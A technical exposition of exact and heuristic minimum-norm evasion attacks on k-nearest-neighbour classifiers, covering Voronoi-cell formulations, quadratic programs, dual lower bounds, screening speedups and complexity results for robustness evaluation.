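# Exact and heuristic minimum-norm evasion attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers

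## The nearest-neighbour rule and the smallest change that alters its answer

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier finds the k labelled examples closest to an input and gives the input the label that most of them have. It has no training phase, since the stored examples (the training points) are themselves the model. Engineers use it for data mining, recommendation and anomaly detection (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*).

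An evasion attack alters an input, without changing the training data, so that a classifier gives it a different label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most work on these attacks concerns neural networks, which have no known efficient general method for finding the smallest alteration that works. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this alteration can be found exactly in polynomial time for a classifier that uses one neighbour (k = 1), although the same task is NP-hard for tree ensembles and ReLU neural networks. With several neighbours, the exact computation soon becomes impractical, and attackers mostly use approximations.

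### The vote and its ties

The training points x₁, …, xₙ are lists of d numbers, with labels y₁, …, yₙ. An input z is also a list of d numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. The classifier f finds the k training points nearest to z and outputs their most common label, f(z).

The rule is incomplete without a way to handle ties, which can occur in the vote or in the ranking. The vote can tie when k is even, or when k is odd and there are three or more classes. The ranking ties when the k-th and (k+1)-th training points are equally far from z, so that the set of k closest points is not unique. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, use two classes and an odd k, which rules out tied votes. They resolve tied rankings "optimistically", classifying the input as positive if any admissible choice of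 k closest points has a positive majority. To show what can go wrong with an even k, they give an example with k = 2, where the positive training points are the odd numbers on the real line and the negative ones are the even numbers. Every input then has one neighbour of each class, so the optimistic rule labels the whole line positive, including the negative training points.

Ties also affect what "smallest change" means. If points exactly on a boundary keep the old label, there is no smallest successful change, because any change that crosses the boundary could be made slightly smaller and still cross it. In practice, an attack can compute the distance to the boundary and then move slightly past it. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) builds such a margin, about 0.00001, into the function that its attack minimises.

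### The attacker's problem

Write δ for the change that the attacker adds to z. The minimum adversarial distance is

ε* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(z + δ) ≠ f(z),

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call the same quantity the robustness radius of the classifier at z. Any new label will do here; a targeted attack asks for a particular one. Some papers compare the new label with the true label of z instead of the predicted one. The two versions agree whenever the classifier gets z right, and many experiments use only such inputs.

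Most attacks on k-NN assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the training set, the value of k and the distance that ranks the neighbours. These fully determine a k-NN classifier, so the attacker can work out its label for any input without querying it. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels, and has to find the decision boundaries by trial. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats white-box and black-box evasion separately in its taxonomy of attacks. The white-box setting is the natural one for measuring robustness, because the smallest change that alters the label does not depend on what the attacker knows.

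A white-box attacker usually attacks a neural network by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. A k-NN classifier has no useful gradient. At almost every input z, a small enough change leaves the k closest training points the same, and therefore the label too. The gradient of the vote is zero at these inputs and undefined where the vote jumps. Using the vote counts instead of the final label does not help, because they are also constant wherever the k closest points stay the same, and they also change in jumps. The distances to individual training points do vary smoothly, so gradient attacks on k-NN replace the vote with a smooth function of those distances. The alternative is to work directly with the regions in which the k closest points stay the same.

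### Bisectors and cells

In a one-dimensional example, training points labelled "circle" are at positions 0 and 2, and those labelled "triangle" are at 6 and 14. With k = 1, the nearest training point changes at the midpoints 1, 4 and 10, but the label changes only at 4. An input at position 3 is therefore classified as a circle, and ε* = 1, its distance from 4.

With k = 3, the three closest points to any input left of 7 are those at 0, 2 and 6, so circle wins by two votes to one. To the right of 7, the point at 14 replaces the point at 0, and triangle wins. For the same input at 3, ε* is now 4. The training point at 6 is a triangle, but the rule classifies that position as circle, so an attacker who moved the input onto the nearest triangle would fail. Of the four possible sets of three points, only two are ever the three closest to an input.

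The bisector of two training points is the set of inputs equally far from both, here just a midpoint. The Voronoi cell of a training point is the region where that point is the closest training point. The order-k Voronoi cell of a set of k training points contains the inputs for which every point in the set is at least as close as every training point outside it. The k-NN label is constant throughout such a cell. Sitawarin and colleagues call a cell adversarial if its majority label differs from that of the original input z, and ε* is the distance from z to the nearest adversarial cell.

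In the plane, under ordinary Euclidean distance, a bisector is the straight line that crosses the segment between the two points at its middle and at a right angle. Cells are convex polygons, some of them stretching off to infinity. In d dimensions the bisector is a hyperplane, the flat (d − 1)-dimensional counterpart of a line, as the lecture text *Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams* (2008) sets out. The algebra takes two lines. An input x is at least as close to a as to c when

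‖x‖² − 2a·x + ‖a‖² ≤ ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²,

and since ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, this is the same as

(a − c)·x ≥ (‖a‖² − ‖c‖²)/2.

The unknown x now appears only to the first power, so the condition is a linear inequality and the inputs that satisfy it fill a half-space. An order-k cell needs one such inequality for each pair of a point in the set and a point outside it. That is k(n − k) inequalities in all, or 2,991 for k = 3 and 1,000 training points. The cell is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron.

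### The distance that ranks neighbours and the norm that measures the change

The problem involves two measures of distance, which can differ. The neighbour metric ranks the training points, which determines the shape of the cells. The perturbation norm measures δ and therefore determines which point of an adversarial cell is nearest to the input. Yang and colleagues, for example, build cells from Euclidean neighbours but report the size of δ in the ℓ∞ norm.

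The usual perturbation norms are ℓ2 (Euclidean length), ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ∞ (the largest single change). Brightening all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, so a result in one norm is a poor guide to a result in another. When the cells are convex polyhedra, the choice of norm makes little computational difference. The constraints are the same for all three, and finding the nearest point is a quadratic program for ℓ2 and a linear program for ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

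Changing the neighbour metric has more serious effects, because the cancellation above may fail. It still holds for Mahalanobis distance, which weights and mixes the features through a positive definite matrix M, because xᵀMx appears on both sides and drops out just as ‖x‖² did. It also holds for cosine comparison, which ranks training points by their angle to the input. The length of x divides out, leaving (a/‖a‖ − c/‖c‖)·x ≥ 0, so every bisector passes through the origin and the cells are cones.

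Under ℓ1 it fails. For a = (0, 0) and c = (4, 2), the ℓ1 bisector rises vertically along x = 3 to (3, 0), runs diagonally to (1, 2), and continues vertically along x = 1. The region closer to a is no longer convex, because (3, 0) and (1, 4) both lie on its edge but their midpoint, (2, 2), is closer to c. If c is moved to (2, 2), every input with x > 2 and y < 0 is equally far from a and c, so the bisector contains whole quadrants of the plane. Jal and Jochemko (2023) prove in *Polyhedral combinatorics of bisectors* that, for two points in general position, the number of flat pieces in an ℓ1 bisector grows at least exponentially with the dimension. A known theorem, cited in *Topological properties of sets represented by an inequality involving distances* (2013), says that only Euclidean norms have hyperplanes for all their bisectors, where Mahalanobis distance counts as Euclidean after a linear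 change of coordinates.

Barceló and colleagues prove that when ℓ1 distance is used both to rank the neighbours and to measure the change, deciding whether an adversarial example lies within a given distance is NP-complete, even for k = 1 with a single training point in each class. If the neighbours are ranked by Euclidean distance instead and ℓ1 is used only to measure the change, the one-neighbour problem can be solved with a modest number of linear programs.

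### Upper bounds, lower bounds and tightness

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex program minimises a convex function, such as the length of δ, over a convex set. If no nearby point in the set gives a smaller value than the current one, then no point in the set does, so standard solvers can reliably find the nearest point of a single cell. The union of the adversarial cells is not usually convex, so the attacker has to solve one program per cell and keep the shortest δ. With many cells, the difficulty comes almost entirely from the number of programs.

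Any δ that changes the label proves that ε* is at most ‖δ‖, so every successful attack gives an upper bound on ε*, even if the method is crude or stops early. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better one might have succeeded.

Proving a lower bound requires an argument that rules out all smaller changes at once. Convex programs allow this because each has a companion maximisation problem, the dual, and every feasible value of the dual is a lower bound on the original minimum. To enter a cell, the input must reach the correct side of every bisector that bounds it, so the distance to any bisector it has yet to cross is a lower bound on the size of the change. The dual combines several bisectors to raise this bound, and for these programs its best value equals the distance to the cell.

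An upper bound on ε* requires only one adversarial cell, but a lower bound has to cover every adversarial cell, since any cell left out might be the nearest. The certified lower bound on ε* is the smallest of the lower bounds on the distances to these cells.

Tightness is how close the size of an attack's change comes to ε*, usually given as the ratio of the two. In the four-point example with k = 3, an attack that moved the input from 3 to 9 would succeed with a change of 6. The true minimum is 4, so the ratio would be 1.5. Often ε* is unknown and the ratio can't be computed, but a lower bound on ε* limits how large the ratio can be. If a certificate ruled out every successful change smaller than 3, the attack's change of 6 would be at most twice the minimum.

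### Why measure the distance at all

A common way to report robustness is to fix a radius r and count the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that no change of size r or less can flip. This is useful when r has some meaning in the application, but it counts an input that flips just beyond r the same as one that flips only at ten times that distance. Yang and colleagues instead average the distance to the adversarial example, and also plot accuracy against a range of radii. If ε* is known for every input, those values give the whole curve. A few very robust inputs can inflate the average, which is a reason to report both the average and the accuracy.

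Under either measure, a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. At a fixed radius, an input that the attack fails to flip counts as robust. In an average of distances, an unnecessarily large δ raises the mean. Sitawarin and Wagner give an example on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their earlier gradient attack on a 5-NN classifier succeeded on 97 per cent of the inputs, with a mean ℓ2 change of 3.32. Their improved attack succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 2.19. A neural network hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) had a mean of 2.83 under a standard gradient attack. The 5-NN classifier therefore appeared more robust than the hardened network under the old attack, but much less robust under the new one.

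Even the corrected ranking is uncertain, because the network's 2.83 is an upper bound too and a stronger attack might lower it. The new attack establishes that the 5-NN classifier's true average on those inputs is at most 2.19. Showing that the network is more robust would require a lower bound on the network's distances.

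## Exact attack on one neighbour: proof and algorithm

A 1-NN classifier gives an input a new label when a training point of another class becomes the closest one. The attacker does not know in advance which point that should be, but can try every candidate because there are fewer than n. Wang and colleagues solve one convex program per candidate and keep the shortest change, whose length is ε*.

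### One quadratic program per candidate

Call a training point "same-class" if its label is the predicted label f(z), and "other-class" if it has any other label. Take one other-class point xⱼ. The attacker needs a change δ that brings the input at least as close to xⱼ as to every same-class point xᵢ:

‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖².

As with any Euclidean bisector, this reduces to a linear inequality:

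(xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ hᵢ, where hᵢ = (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²)/2.

The number hᵢ depends only on the starting input and the two training points. It is positive if z starts out closer to xᵢ than to xⱼ, and negative if z is already on xⱼ's side of their bisector. The problem for xⱼ is then:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to (xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ hᵢ for every same-class point xᵢ.

Minimising half the squared length simplifies the algebra later and does not change which δ is shortest. The problem is a convex quadratic program (QP), because its objective is convex and quadratic and its constraints are linear. It always has a solution, since δ = xⱼ − z moves the input onto xⱼ and satisfies every constraint. If εⱼ is the length of the shortest δ for xⱼ, then ε* is the smallest εⱼ over all other-class points.

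### Why other-class points need not be compared with each other

None of these constraints involves any other-class point besides xⱼ, so the nearest point to the solution for xⱼ may be a different other-class point. The program searches a region that contains the Voronoi cell of xⱼ and is often larger, and the regions for different candidates overlap.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves that the minimum is still correct. Let Uⱼ be the set of inputs at least as close to xⱼ as to every same-class point. An input belongs to at least one Uⱼ exactly when some other-class point is at least as close to it as every same-class point, which is also the condition for being in an adversarial cell, including its boundary. The sets Uⱼ and the adversarial cells therefore have the same union, and the distance from z to that union is the smallest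 of the distances from z to the individual sets Uⱼ. If the solution for xⱼ is closer to another other-class point xₗ than to xⱼ, the label there has still changed, and the solution for xₗ is a change that is at least as short.

Yang and colleagues solve the same problem with full Voronoi cells, as part of a more general attack on classifiers that divide the input space into polyhedra. Each full cell needs n − 1 constraints. Leaving out the comparisons between other-class points reduces the number of constraints to the number of same-class points, about a tenth as many in a data set with ten equal classes. Yang and colleagues also credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with finding the exact 1-NN attack at about the same time, in work on adversarial training of neural networks.

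A targeted attack needs different constraints. Only points with the target label are candidates. For each candidate, the perturbed input must be at least as close to it as to every point with any other label, including labels that are neither the original nor the target. Comparisons between two points with the target label are still unnecessary.

### Running time

The attacker solves fewer than n convex quadratic programs, each with d variables and fewer than n constraints. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole attack takes polynomial time.

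Computing the Voronoi diagram first would be far slower. According to Wang and colleagues, it takes on the order of n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ steps, and for images of 784 pixels the exponent is 392. A cell defined by a short list of inequalities can have an enormous number of corners and edges, each at the intersection of several bisectors, and the point nearest to z can be on any of them. A QP solver works directly from the inequalities without listing the corners.

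### A worked example

Let z = (0, 0). The same-class points are a₁ = (−1, 0), a₂ = (2, 1) and a₃ = (2, −2), and the other-class points are b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (5, 0). The closest training point to z is a₁, at distance 1. Writing δ = (δ₁, δ₂), the program for b₁ has three constraints:

| Same-class point | Condition for b₁ to be at least as close | Distance from z to the bisector |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (−1, 0) | 5δ₁ ≥ 7.5 | 1.50 |
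| a₂ = (2, 1) | 2δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 5.5 | 2.46 |
| a₃ = (2, −2) | 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 4 | 1.41 |

An attacker who moves z straight towards b₁ keeps δ₂ = 0. The condition for a₂ is then the last to be met, at δ₁ = 2.75, so this perturbation has norm 2.75.

Moving slightly down as well as right requires a smaller change, because it takes the input away from a₂. The point of a₂'s bisector nearest to z is (2.2, −1.1), at distance 2.46, but this is so far down that a₃ becomes the closest training point and the label does not change. The best change is δ = (2.5, −0.5), where the bisectors for a₂ and a₃ cross. The input is then at distance 1.58 from each of b₁, a₂ and a₃. The length of δ is √6.5 ≈ 2.55.

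For b₂, the shortest change that satisfies the three corresponding conditions has length 3.21. It ends at about (3.17, −0.5), which is closer to b₁ than to b₂, so omitting the comparison between b₁ and b₂ changes the result of this individual program. The true Voronoi cell of b₂ begins at the line halfway between b₁ and b₂, at distance 4.5 from z. Neither distance affects ε*, which is 2.55.

### Why searching along straight lines fails

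Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, describe a simpler method for one neighbour. The attacker moves z in a straight line towards each training point of another class, stops when the label changes, and keeps the shortest of these moves. They state that this finds the optimal adversarial example in a number of steps proportional to n.

The example above disproves this. Both b₁ and b₂ lie on the horizontal axis, so the search tries only that line and returns 2.75, about 8 per cent more than the minimum. The attacker only has to reach the region where an other-class point is closest, not b₁ itself, and the nearest part of that region can be in a different direction from b₁.

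Wang and colleagues point out that the error has no upper limit. Suppose z = (0, 0), the only same-class point is (20, 0), and the only other-class point is (20, 2). Their bisector is the horizontal line at height 1, so z can reach it by moving up by 1. The straight line from z to (20, 2) meets the bisector at (10, 1), a distance of 10.05. Moving the two training points farther to the right makes this distance grow without limit, while the true minimum stays at 1.

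The straight-line search does at least change the label. Projecting z onto a single bisector may not achieve even that, as (2.2, −1.1) shows.

### Stepping past the boundary

The program's solution always lies on at least one bisector, where xⱼ is tied with a same-class point. If ties keep the old label, the attacker has to move slightly further.

For any fixed odd k, Barceló and colleagues solve a linear program to find a direction that leads from the solution into the interior of the region, away from all the bisectors on which the solution lies. With one neighbour, the direction towards xⱼ always works. The constraints are linear and xⱼ satisfies them all strictly, so any point partway between the solution and xⱼ does too. In the example, moving a thousandth of the way from (2.5, −0.5) to b₁ gives (2.5015, −0.4995). This makes b₁ strictly the closest point and lengthens the change by less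 than 0.002.

The exception is a training set that contains the same input under two labels. Every point is equally far from both copies, so the other-class copy can never be strictly closer. If ties keep the old label, the attacker has to exclude the other-class copy from the candidates.

Barceló and colleagues handle ties similarly when deciding whether any successful change has size at most r. If ties go to the new label, such a change exists when the program's minimum is at most r. If ties go to the old label, the minimum must be strictly less than r to leave room for the extra step.

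### Other norms and limits on pixel values

To write an ℓ∞ attack as a linear program, the attacker introduces one extra variable v, which limits the change to every coordinate:

minimise v subject to (xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ hᵢ for every same-class xᵢ, and −v ≤ δₗ ≤ v for every coordinate l.

This has d + 1 variables, and 2d constraints in addition to those for the bisectors. For ℓ1, each coordinate has its own limit tₗ:

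minimise t₁ + … + t_d subject to the same bisector constraints, and −tₗ ≤ δₗ ≤ tₗ for every l.

That makes 2d variables, again with 2d additional constraints.

In the worked example, the ℓ∞ minimum is 2.5, from the same change (2.5, −0.5). Adding half of a₃'s condition to a₂'s gives 3δ₁ ≥ 7.5, so δ₁ must be at least 2.5 to reach b₁'s region. Reaching b₂'s region requires 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 10, which is impossible if both coordinates change by less than 2.5. The ℓ1 minimum is 2.75, from the change (2.75, 0). The straight line to b₁ is optimal here because moving down adds more to the ℓ1 norm than the resulting reduction in δ₁ removes.

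An altered image must also have valid pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, for example, no pixel can be −0.2. Voráček and Hein therefore require every coordinate of z + δ to stay between 0 and 1. This adds 2d linear inequalities, so the same solvers still work, and the problem still has a solution because the training images are within the limits. The restriction can only make ε* larger, so leaving it out can make a classifier look less robust than it is. With a similar restriction in the example, where the attacker cannot lower the second coordinate of z, the minimum ℓ2 change rises from 2.55 to 2.75.

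Voráček and Hein also work out the complexity of the one-neighbour problem for each combination of neighbour metric and perturbation norm, with coordinates limited to the range from 0 to 1:

| Distance that ranks the neighbours | Change measured in ℓ1 | Change measured in ℓ2 | Change measured in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
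| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The case in the top row is polynomial even though ℓ1 cells need not be convex. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most r. Moving every coordinate towards xⱼ by r, or stopping at xⱼ's value if that is closer, lowers the ℓ1 distance to xⱼ as much as possible. Compared with this move, any other could end farther from some same-class point, but it would end farther from xⱼ by at least as much. The same altered input is therefore the best choice against all same-class points at once, and testing it shows whether r is large enough. A search over r then finds the smallest value that works.

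### The dual problem

A solver that finds the change (2.5, −0.5) also needs a way to know that nothing shorter works. The proof comes from adding constraints together. Take the condition for a₂ once and the condition for a₃ a quarter of a time. Any δ that satisfies both also satisfies their sum:

2.5δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ ≥ 6.5.

This describes a half-space at distance 6.5/√(2.5² + 0.5²) = √6.5 from z, so no change shorter than √6.5 can make b₁ closer than all the same-class points.

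For the general case, let A be the matrix with one row xⱼ − xᵢ for each same-class point, and let h be the list of the numbers hᵢ. The constraints are then Aδ ≥ h. Give each constraint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, called its multiplier, and define

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − λ·(Aδ − h).

If δ satisfies the constraints, the term subtracted is zero or positive, so L is at most ½‖δ‖². The smallest value of L over all δ, allowed or not, is therefore a lower bound on the program's minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Aᵀλ, and substituting this into L gives

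D(λ) = λ·h − ½‖Aᵀλ‖².

The dual problem is to maximise D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0. Any λ ≥ 0 with D(λ) > 0, optimal or not, gives the lower bound εⱼ ≥ √(2D(λ)).

Wang and colleagues use Slater's condition to show that the best value of D equals the program's minimum (strong duality). The condition requires at least one δ that satisfies every constraint strictly, and xⱼ − z does so as long as no same-class point coincides with xⱼ. At the best λ, δ = Aᵀλ is the shortest change, so the attacker can solve the dual alone and compute the attack from its solution. In the example, the best multipliers are 0 for a₁, 1 for a₂ and 0.25 for a₃. They give δ = (2, −1) + 0.25 × (2, 2) = (2.5, −0.5) and D = 6.5 − 3.25 = 3.25, which is half of ‖δ‖² = 6.5.

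### A lower bound from one constraint

The simplest useful choice of λ has a single nonzero multiplier. If only λᵢ is nonzero, D is a quadratic function of one variable and is largest at λᵢ = hᵢ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖². The resulting bound is

εⱼ ≥ (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This is the distance from z to the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ. Taking the largest such bound for each xⱼ, and then the smallest of these over all the other-class points, gives a lower bound on ε*.

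In the example, the largest bound is 2.46 for b₁ and 3.16 for b₂, both from a₂, so ε* is at least 2.46. The straight line to b₁ gives an upper bound of 2.75. These two bounds place ε* in a fairly narrow range before any program is solved.

An older bound uses only the triangle inequality: ε* is at least half the difference between the distance to the nearest other-class point and the distance to the nearest same-class point. In the example this is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. It has the advantage of working for any distance, but for Euclidean neighbours it is never better than the one-constraint bound. To see why, factor the difference of squares:

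(‖z − xⱼ‖ − ‖z − xᵢ‖)/2 × (‖z − xⱼ‖ + ‖z − xᵢ‖)/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖.

The second factor is at least 1, because the direct distance from xᵢ to xⱼ cannot exceed the distance through z. The improvement can be large. Voráček and Hein report mean bounds of 0.39 and 1.86 for the two methods on one handwritten-digit classifier, where the exact mean was 1.99.

For other norms, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes the dual norm of xⱼ − xᵢ, which is its ℓ1 length for an ℓ∞ attack and its largest absolute coordinate for an ℓ1 attack. The tightness of the bound depends on the norm. In the example, the ℓ∞ bound is 1.83 against a true minimum of 2.5, while the ℓ1 bound of 2.75 is exact.

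Voráček and Hein give a simple test for when the lower bound on ε* is exact. They take the pair of training points that produces the bound and find the nearest point to z on the far side of the pair's bisector. If that point also satisfies the constraints for all the other same-class points, it solves the full program, and its distance from z is ε*. In the ℓ2 version of the example, the test fails because (2.2, −1.1) violates the constraint for a₃. In the ℓ1 version, the corresponding point, (2.75, 0), satisfies all the constraints.

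### Greedy coordinate ascent

The method runs in polynomial time but is still too slow to be practical. Wang and colleagues found that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single program with n = 6,000. An MNIST input has about 54,000 other-class points, and at that rate, solving one program for each would take more than 12 days.

The faster solver exploits the sparsity of the multipliers, most of which are zero at the optimum. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, which means that z + δ lies on the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ. In d dimensions, d bisectors in general position meet in a single point, so at most d of them are needed to determine the solution. The actual number is often much smaller. In a test on 100 MNIST programs, the programs averaged about 7,600 multipliers, of which only about 50 were nonzero.

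The method is called greedy coordinate ascent. It starts with every multiplier at zero, so that δ is zero too, and changes one multiplier at a time:

1. For each constraint, compute the shortfall gᵢ = hᵢ − (xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ. This is also the slope of D with respect to λᵢ. It is positive if the current δ violates the constraint and negative if there is room to spare.
2. Pick the multiplier for which a step of size gᵢ would produce the largest change, taking into account that λᵢ cannot go below zero. A constraint with room to spare and a multiplier of zero is never picked.
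3. Replace λᵢ by λᵢ + gᵢ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², or by zero if that is negative. Update δ and the shortfalls.

Unless the multiplier stops at zero, step 3 moves the altered input exactly onto the chosen bisector. This usually puts it slightly off the bisectors chosen earlier, which later steps correct.

For b₁ in the example, the initial shortfalls are 7.5, 5.5 and 4. The solver picks a₁, sets its multiplier to 0.3, and moves δ to (1.5, 0). The largest shortfall is now 2.5, for a₂. Setting that multiplier to 0.5 moves δ to (2.5, −0.5), which is already the optimum, but the proof that nothing shorter works is incomplete. The multiplier for a₁ is still 0.3 even though the input is well past a₁'s bisector, and D is only 1.75. Further steps reduce the multiplier for a₁ to zero and bring the other two towards 1 and 0.25.

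If the solver stops early, the current value of D still gives a valid lower bound. The current δ may not be a valid attack, because it can fall just short of some bisector. The attacker can repair it by moving the input towards xⱼ until the label changes.

Sitawarin and colleagues use the same solver in their attack. When they compare exact attacks on one neighbour, they attribute the slower times of Yang and colleagues' implementation to its general-purpose commercial solver.

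### Sorting and screening

Even with a fast solver, solving 54,000 programs per input takes a lot of computation, and almost all of it is unnecessary. The attacker needs only the smallest εⱼ, so it can skip any candidate whose one-constraint lower bound is at least as large as the smallest change found so far. In the example, the program for b₁ gives 2.55, so the attacker can discard b₂, whose bound is 3.16, without solving its program.

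Finding a short change early rules out more of the remaining candidates, so Wang and colleagues sort the other-class points by their distance from z and start with the nearest, which tends to allow a short change. Before solving each program, they compute the bound for that candidate using a few same-class points. Eight were enough in their experiments, since one sufficiently large bound discards a candidate. On MNIST, sorting and screening together reduced the average number of programs per input from about 54,000 to 2.53. With screening alone, the average was 25.49.

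Sorting also often lets the search stop early. By the triangle-inequality bound, xⱼ cannot improve on the best change so far if its distance from z is more than the distance from z to the nearest same-class point plus twice the size of that change. In the example this limit is 1 + 2 × 2.55 = 6.10. The search can stop at the first candidate farther away than that, because all later ones are at least as far.

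A separate screening rule removes constraints from the remaining programs. If z is already on xⱼ's side of a bisector, and farther from that bisector than the length of the solution, the solution cannot reach the bisector. The multiplier for that constraint must therefore be zero, so the solver can leave the constraint out. The length of the solution is not yet known, but any upper bound on it works. Wang and colleagues suggest the distance from z to xⱼ.

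Suppose the example had a fourth same-class point at (−10, 0). Its bisector with b₁ is the vertical line 3 units to the left of z, on the opposite side from b₁. The distance from z to b₁ gives an upper bound of 4, which is too loose to remove the constraint. The straight-line attack gives an upper bound of 2.75, which is less than 3, so we can remove the constraint.

The dual also makes it possible to stop solving a program early. Every value of D gives a lower bound on εⱼ, and D tends to rise as the solver works. Voráček and Hein stop as soon as this bound exceeds the smallest change found so far, as do Sitawarin and colleagues, because the candidate can no longer yield a smaller one.

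Voráček and Hein apply these methods to nearest-prototype classifiers, which use the 1-NN rule on a smaller set of learned points instead of the training data. They first apply the test for an exact bound and solve programs only for the inputs that fail it. For ℓ2 changes to MNIST digits, with 4,000 prototypes, the test settled 32.6 per cent of the correctly classified inputs. The others needed 1.77 programs each on average, out of a possible 3,600. For a classifier with 1,280 prototypes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the test settled 73 per cent of the inputs, and the rest needed 1.35 programs each.

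These savings do not affect the answer, because the attacker discards a candidate only after proving that it cannot give a shorter change. The size of the savings depends on the data. If many other-class points are almost equally good candidates, their lower bounds may all fall below the length of the best change found so far, and the attacker then has to solve a program for each. In the worst case, the attacker solves one program per other-class point, so the running time is still polynomial.

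## Complexity results for several neighbours

The attacker solves at most one convex program for each training point of another class when the classifier uses one neighbour. With k neighbours, the label depends on a set of k training points, so the attacker has to find the right set as well as the right change to the input. The number of possible sets grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of training points, and probably no general algorithm avoids that growth when k is large.

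### Counting the cells

As Yang and colleagues point out, there are at most C(n, k) order-k cells, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. With at most k(n − k) constraints per cell, 1,000 training points give:

| k | Order-k cells, at most | Constraints per cell, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 2,991 |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | 4,975 |

Going from one neighbour to three roughly triples the size of each program but multiplies the number of cells by more than 166,000.

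Some sets of k points have no cell, as in the earlier example with four points on a line. The k closest points on a line are always consecutive, so 1,000 points have at most 998 cells for k = 3. In high dimensions, every set of k points can have a cell. The difference between an input's squared distances to two training points is a linear function of the input. If d is at least n − 1 and the points are in general position, the differences between one training point and each of the others can take any combination of values. Every ranking of the training points by distance then occurs for some input, so any k of them are the closest points to some input. For example, 785 points in general position in 784 dimensions have all 80,314,920 possible cells for k = 3.

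### A shorter list for two classes

With two classes and an odd k, the attacker does not have to specify all k neighbours, because the altered input gets the label of whichever class first reaches (k + 1)/2 points, counting from the nearest. In the condition that Barceló and colleagues derive from this, the attacker chooses (k + 1)/2 points from the other class and ignores at most (k − 1)/2 points from the original class. The label changes if every chosen point is at least as close to the altered input as every original-class point that the attacker does not ignore, assuming that ties go to the new label.

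The condition is sufficient because the ball around the altered input that just reaches the farthest chosen point contains all (k + 1)/2 chosen other-class points. The only same-class points strictly inside it are the excused ones, which are too few to form a majority. Conversely, if an altered input has the new label, the attacker can meet the condition by choosing its (k + 1)/2 closest other-class points and excusing the same-class points among its k nearest neighbours. Excusing fewer points than the maximum never helps, because it only adds constraints.

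For k = 3, Wang and colleagues use the same description, requiring two other-class points to be closer than every same-class point except one. With 500 points in each class, this gives 62,375,000 programs with 998 constraints each. Searching the full adversarial cells would take up to 83,083,500 programs with 2,991 constraints each. For k = 5, their description gives about 2.6 trillion programs with 1,494 constraints each, compared with about 4.1 trillion programs with 4,975 for the full cells. The saving is useful, but the number of programs still grows as nᵏ because each one involves a choice of k points.

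This description fails with more than two classes, because a label can then win with fewer than (k + 1)/2 votes. With k = 5, two votes are enough if the other three neighbours all have different labels. Barceló and colleagues can extend their algorithm to more classes, but its running time is then exponential in the number of labels, and they list the general case as an open question. For a fixed k, searching the full order-k cells seems to solve the general case in polynomial time. The k points that define a cell determine the winning label for any number of classes, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties, and the number of cells does not depend on the number of labels.

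### The worked example with three neighbours

In the earlier example, z is at (0, 0), the same-class points are a₁ = (−1, 0), a₂ = (2, 1) and a₃ = (2, −2), and the other-class points are b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (5, 0). With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of z are a₁, a₂ and a₃, so z keeps its original label.

Five points have ten possible triples. Only three of these have an other-class majority, and each consists of b₁, b₂ and one same-class point. The attacker therefore has to bring both b₁ and b₂ close, and can only choose which same-class point to excuse:

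| Excused point | Shortest change | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ | (2, 1.25) | 2.36 |
| a₃ | (3, −1) | 3.16 |
| a₁ | (3.17, −0.5) | 3.21 |

Each program has four constraints. When the attacker excuses a₂, both b₁ and b₂ must be at least as close as a₁ and a₃:

- b₁ against a₁: 5δ₁ ≥ 7.5
- b₁ against a₃: 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 4
- b₂ against a₁: 6δ₁ ≥ 12
- b₂ against a₃: 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 8.5

The last two conditions hold with equality at the solution, so b₂, the farther of the two other-class points, determines the answer. The full cell for b₁, b₂ and a₂ would also require a₂ to be at least as close as a₁ and a₃, but the vote does not depend on these two constraints.

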